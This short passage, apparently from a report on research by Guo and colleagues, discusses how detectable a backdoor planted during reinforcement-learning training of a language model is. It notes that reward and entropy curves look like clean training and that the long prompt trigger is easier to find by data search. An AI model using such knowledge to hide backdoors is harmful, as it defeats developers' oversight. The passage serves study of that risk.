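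The attack would be hard to notice from ordinary training statistics, because the average reward and entropy followed much the same course as in clean training. But the trigger is a long set of instructions in the prompt, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a targeted search of the training data is more likely to find it than a single-word trigger, even if it is disguised.
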